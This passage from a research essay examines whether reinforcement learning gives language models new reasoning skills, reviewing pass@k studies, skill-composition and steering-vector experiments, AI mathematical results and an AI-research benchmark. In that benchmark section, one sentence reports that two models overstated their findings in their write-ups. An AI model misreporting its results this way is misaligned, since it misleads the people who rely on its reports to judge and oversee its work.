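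Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read the base model's correct solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25 problems. They also found that the base model gave the trained model's solutions a fairly high probability per token, which they took as a sign that it could already produce them. This probability test covered only two problems, and it is weaker evidence than the pass@k comparison because a solution can consist of familiar-looking steps that the base model would almost never put together.

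Yue and colleagues got a different result from distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled model did better than its base model at every number of attempts. They concluded that models trained with the reinforcement learning methods of the time stayed within the base model's abilities, and suggested that larger training runs or interaction with an environment might change this.

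Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, replied that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is already almost 1. More training on that problem can hardly raise the figure, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model writes. They followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training and found that it became able to solve some problems it had previously failed 256 times in a row, but a larger number went from solvable to failing all 256 attempts. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

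However, a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average will still fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. For some of the newly solvable problems, training may therefore have made rare successes common. The largest gain from the training method that Chen and colleagues propose was also on a small test. Pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 30 problems of a 2025 competition, a gain of three problems, and by at most 0.4 points on three larger benchmarks.

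Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary training has trouble with the hardest problems. A common algorithm compares each attempt's reward r with the average r̄ for the group:

advantage = (r − r̄) / (standard deviation of the rewards + a small constant)

If every attempt fails, r and r̄ are both 0, so the advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the reward. Chen and colleagues avoided this by penalising the failed attempts directly. Cai and colleagues instead selected 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability in each of three rounds, gave it solutions based on a teacher's guidance, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This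 result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' view that new methods may have to come from outside the model, but it also suggests that a model may need very few examples of them.

### New skills from old ones

Both sides of this dispute may be right about different parts of a solution. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will complete it about 12% of the time. The base model could already perform every step, but for practical purposes the complete solution is new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes this kind of argument for new capabilities.

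Experiments on combining skills give mixed results. Yuan, Chen and colleagues report in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that models can learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing ones they already have. The ability to compose carried over to a different task if the model already had that task's basic skills. They did not see this transfer after ordinary next-token training on the same data. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended composition to chains of three to five algebra problems only if the model had first trained on two-problem examples. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model had all the separate skills. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both.

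How the parts are combined also matters. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The expression (5 + 3) × (7 − 2) = 40 joins two separate results, while 3 + (7 × (5 − 2)) = 24 nests one calculation inside another. Trained models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and could build expressions with unfamiliar structures, so they were reusing parts. However, they learned balanced expressions like the first example sooner, and remained unreliable on expressions nested on the right, like the second.

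These results concern how a model learns to combine skills, not whether it fetches or synthesises programs when someone uses it. Even if reinforcement learning adds no new skill, a model that combines old skills in an order it has never used before is synthesising a program in Chollet's sense.

### Knowing how and knowing when

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked for the added ability inside the models. They compared nine reasoning models with the base models they came from, as follows:

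1. Train a very small sparse autoencoder on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. Its features, between 5 and 15 in the versions they used, sort sentences into types of reasoning step.
2. For each type, train a vector that makes the base model produce that kind of step when added to its activations.
3. Let the base model write the solution. Wherever the two models disagree about the next token, use the reasoning model's activations to identify the type of step, and add the matching vector to the base model.

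This resembles the function-vector experiments, except that the researchers switch between vectors as the solution progresses. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Base model with vectors | Reasoning model | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
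| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |

Across three benchmarks, the vectors closed about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning while steering only about 5–12% of the tokens. For distilled models, they closed about 11%. Random vectors of the same size made the base model perform worse than using no vectors, and choosing the type of step at random removed most of the benefit. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already had, whereas distillation adds new ones.

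That is good evidence for a store of reusable functions, and it agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings on distillation. But the base model had a lot of help in these experiments. The researchers ran the reasoning model alongside it throughout to identify where its next token was wrong and what kind of step to take, and they had trained the vectors to imitate the reasoning model's tokens. All four models trained purely by reinforcement learning also belong to one family. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the figures for distillation might be low partly because the method failed to find some vectors.

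Deciding when to use each step is a large part of reasoning. A programmer who knows every command in a language still has to decide which to use next, and most of programming consists of these decisions. If reinforcement learning teaches a model to choose its next step well on unfamiliar problems, it teaches the ability that Chollet said was missing.

Other evidence from inside the models is mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features whose link with reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end, and argues that the training built these behaviours from scratch. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning changes which outputs a model produces but not how it represents arithmetic errors. The two findings are compatible because a model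 could acquire new reasoning habits without changing how it represents errors. A feature could also exist before training and become involved in reasoning only later.

### Mathematical discoveries

ARC puzzles are new to the model, but people design them and know the answers. Open problems in mathematics meet the first half of Chollet's 2024 condition more clearly, because nobody could have put a solution in the training data.

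In October 2026, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm's worst-case running time grows exponentially with n, so adding some fixed number of variables always doubles it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) describes an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, and reports that an internal Claude model found its core with no human input. OpenAI's refutation came with a proof that a computer had checked line by line. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). In November, AI also contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis,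 an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

No model could have retrieved these results from memory, and a template with new numbers inserted is very unlikely to have produced them. They rule out the strong version of the program-store account, in which a model can only reapply procedures it has already learned. The revised version can accommodate them, because a model could have searched through combinations of known techniques until one worked. Mathematicians also build new proofs from known techniques. But this explanation came after the fact. If the models had failed, Chollet could have said that the search was too shallow or that the models had too few techniques to combine. The account still lacks the measure of distance it would need to predict which open problems a model will solve.

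The second half of Chollet's condition, picking up new skills efficiently, is harder to judge from a finished proof, because a model might have found the proof with a few good ideas or after an enormous number of failed attempts. Chollet would count the first as much stronger evidence of intelligence.

The same model can also perform very differently on different tests. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, yet scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the official harness. The lost reasoning explains part of the difference, but even with OpenAI's harness, the model scored below the company's estimate of the average human tester's score on the public games.

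Models failed more clearly in a test of AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

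On the program-store account, knowing the method should help, but the two models that knew it were also newer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing it. A missing program doesn't explain their remaining shortfall as easily, since they had the main idea and still couldn't make full use of it.

Feedback may explain most of the difference between the proofs and the training method. A proof checker can definitively establish whether each step is valid with little computation, so a model can try many combinations and keep only what works. An experiment in machine learning costs money, takes time and can give a misleading result by chance. This is close to the first weakness Chollet saw in o3, that a search is only as good as the method used to evaluate it. The comparison is rough, though, because the laboratories made some of the mathematical discoveries with internal models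 that may have been stronger than the ones Epoch tested.

### How much of a reasoning run circuits explain

Research on circuits currently explains very little about these achievements. An attribution graph traces how a model arrives at one token. A single o3 attempt at an ARC puzzle runs to 56,000 tokens, so it would need 56,000 graphs, and the method usually gave inadequate explanations even on much shorter prompts. It also doesn't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens, which matters more in a long solution because the model has to find the right intermediate result among thousands of lines.

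The sentence types that Venhoff and colleagues found cover whole solutions, but at a much coarser level. Classifying a sentence as a check of an earlier result doesn't explain how the model checks it, or why it does so at that point. Nobody has published a circuit-level account of how a model found a new proof.

Reading a model's chain of thought can't fully replace examining its internals, because a model's description of its own working can be wrong, as Haiku's description of its addition was. If a chain of thought is a program, changing a line should change what the model does next, and a line that has no effect isn't part of the program, even if it looks sensible. Researchers can test this by editing the text, without understanding any circuits. They would still need to examine the model's internals to explain how it carries out each line.
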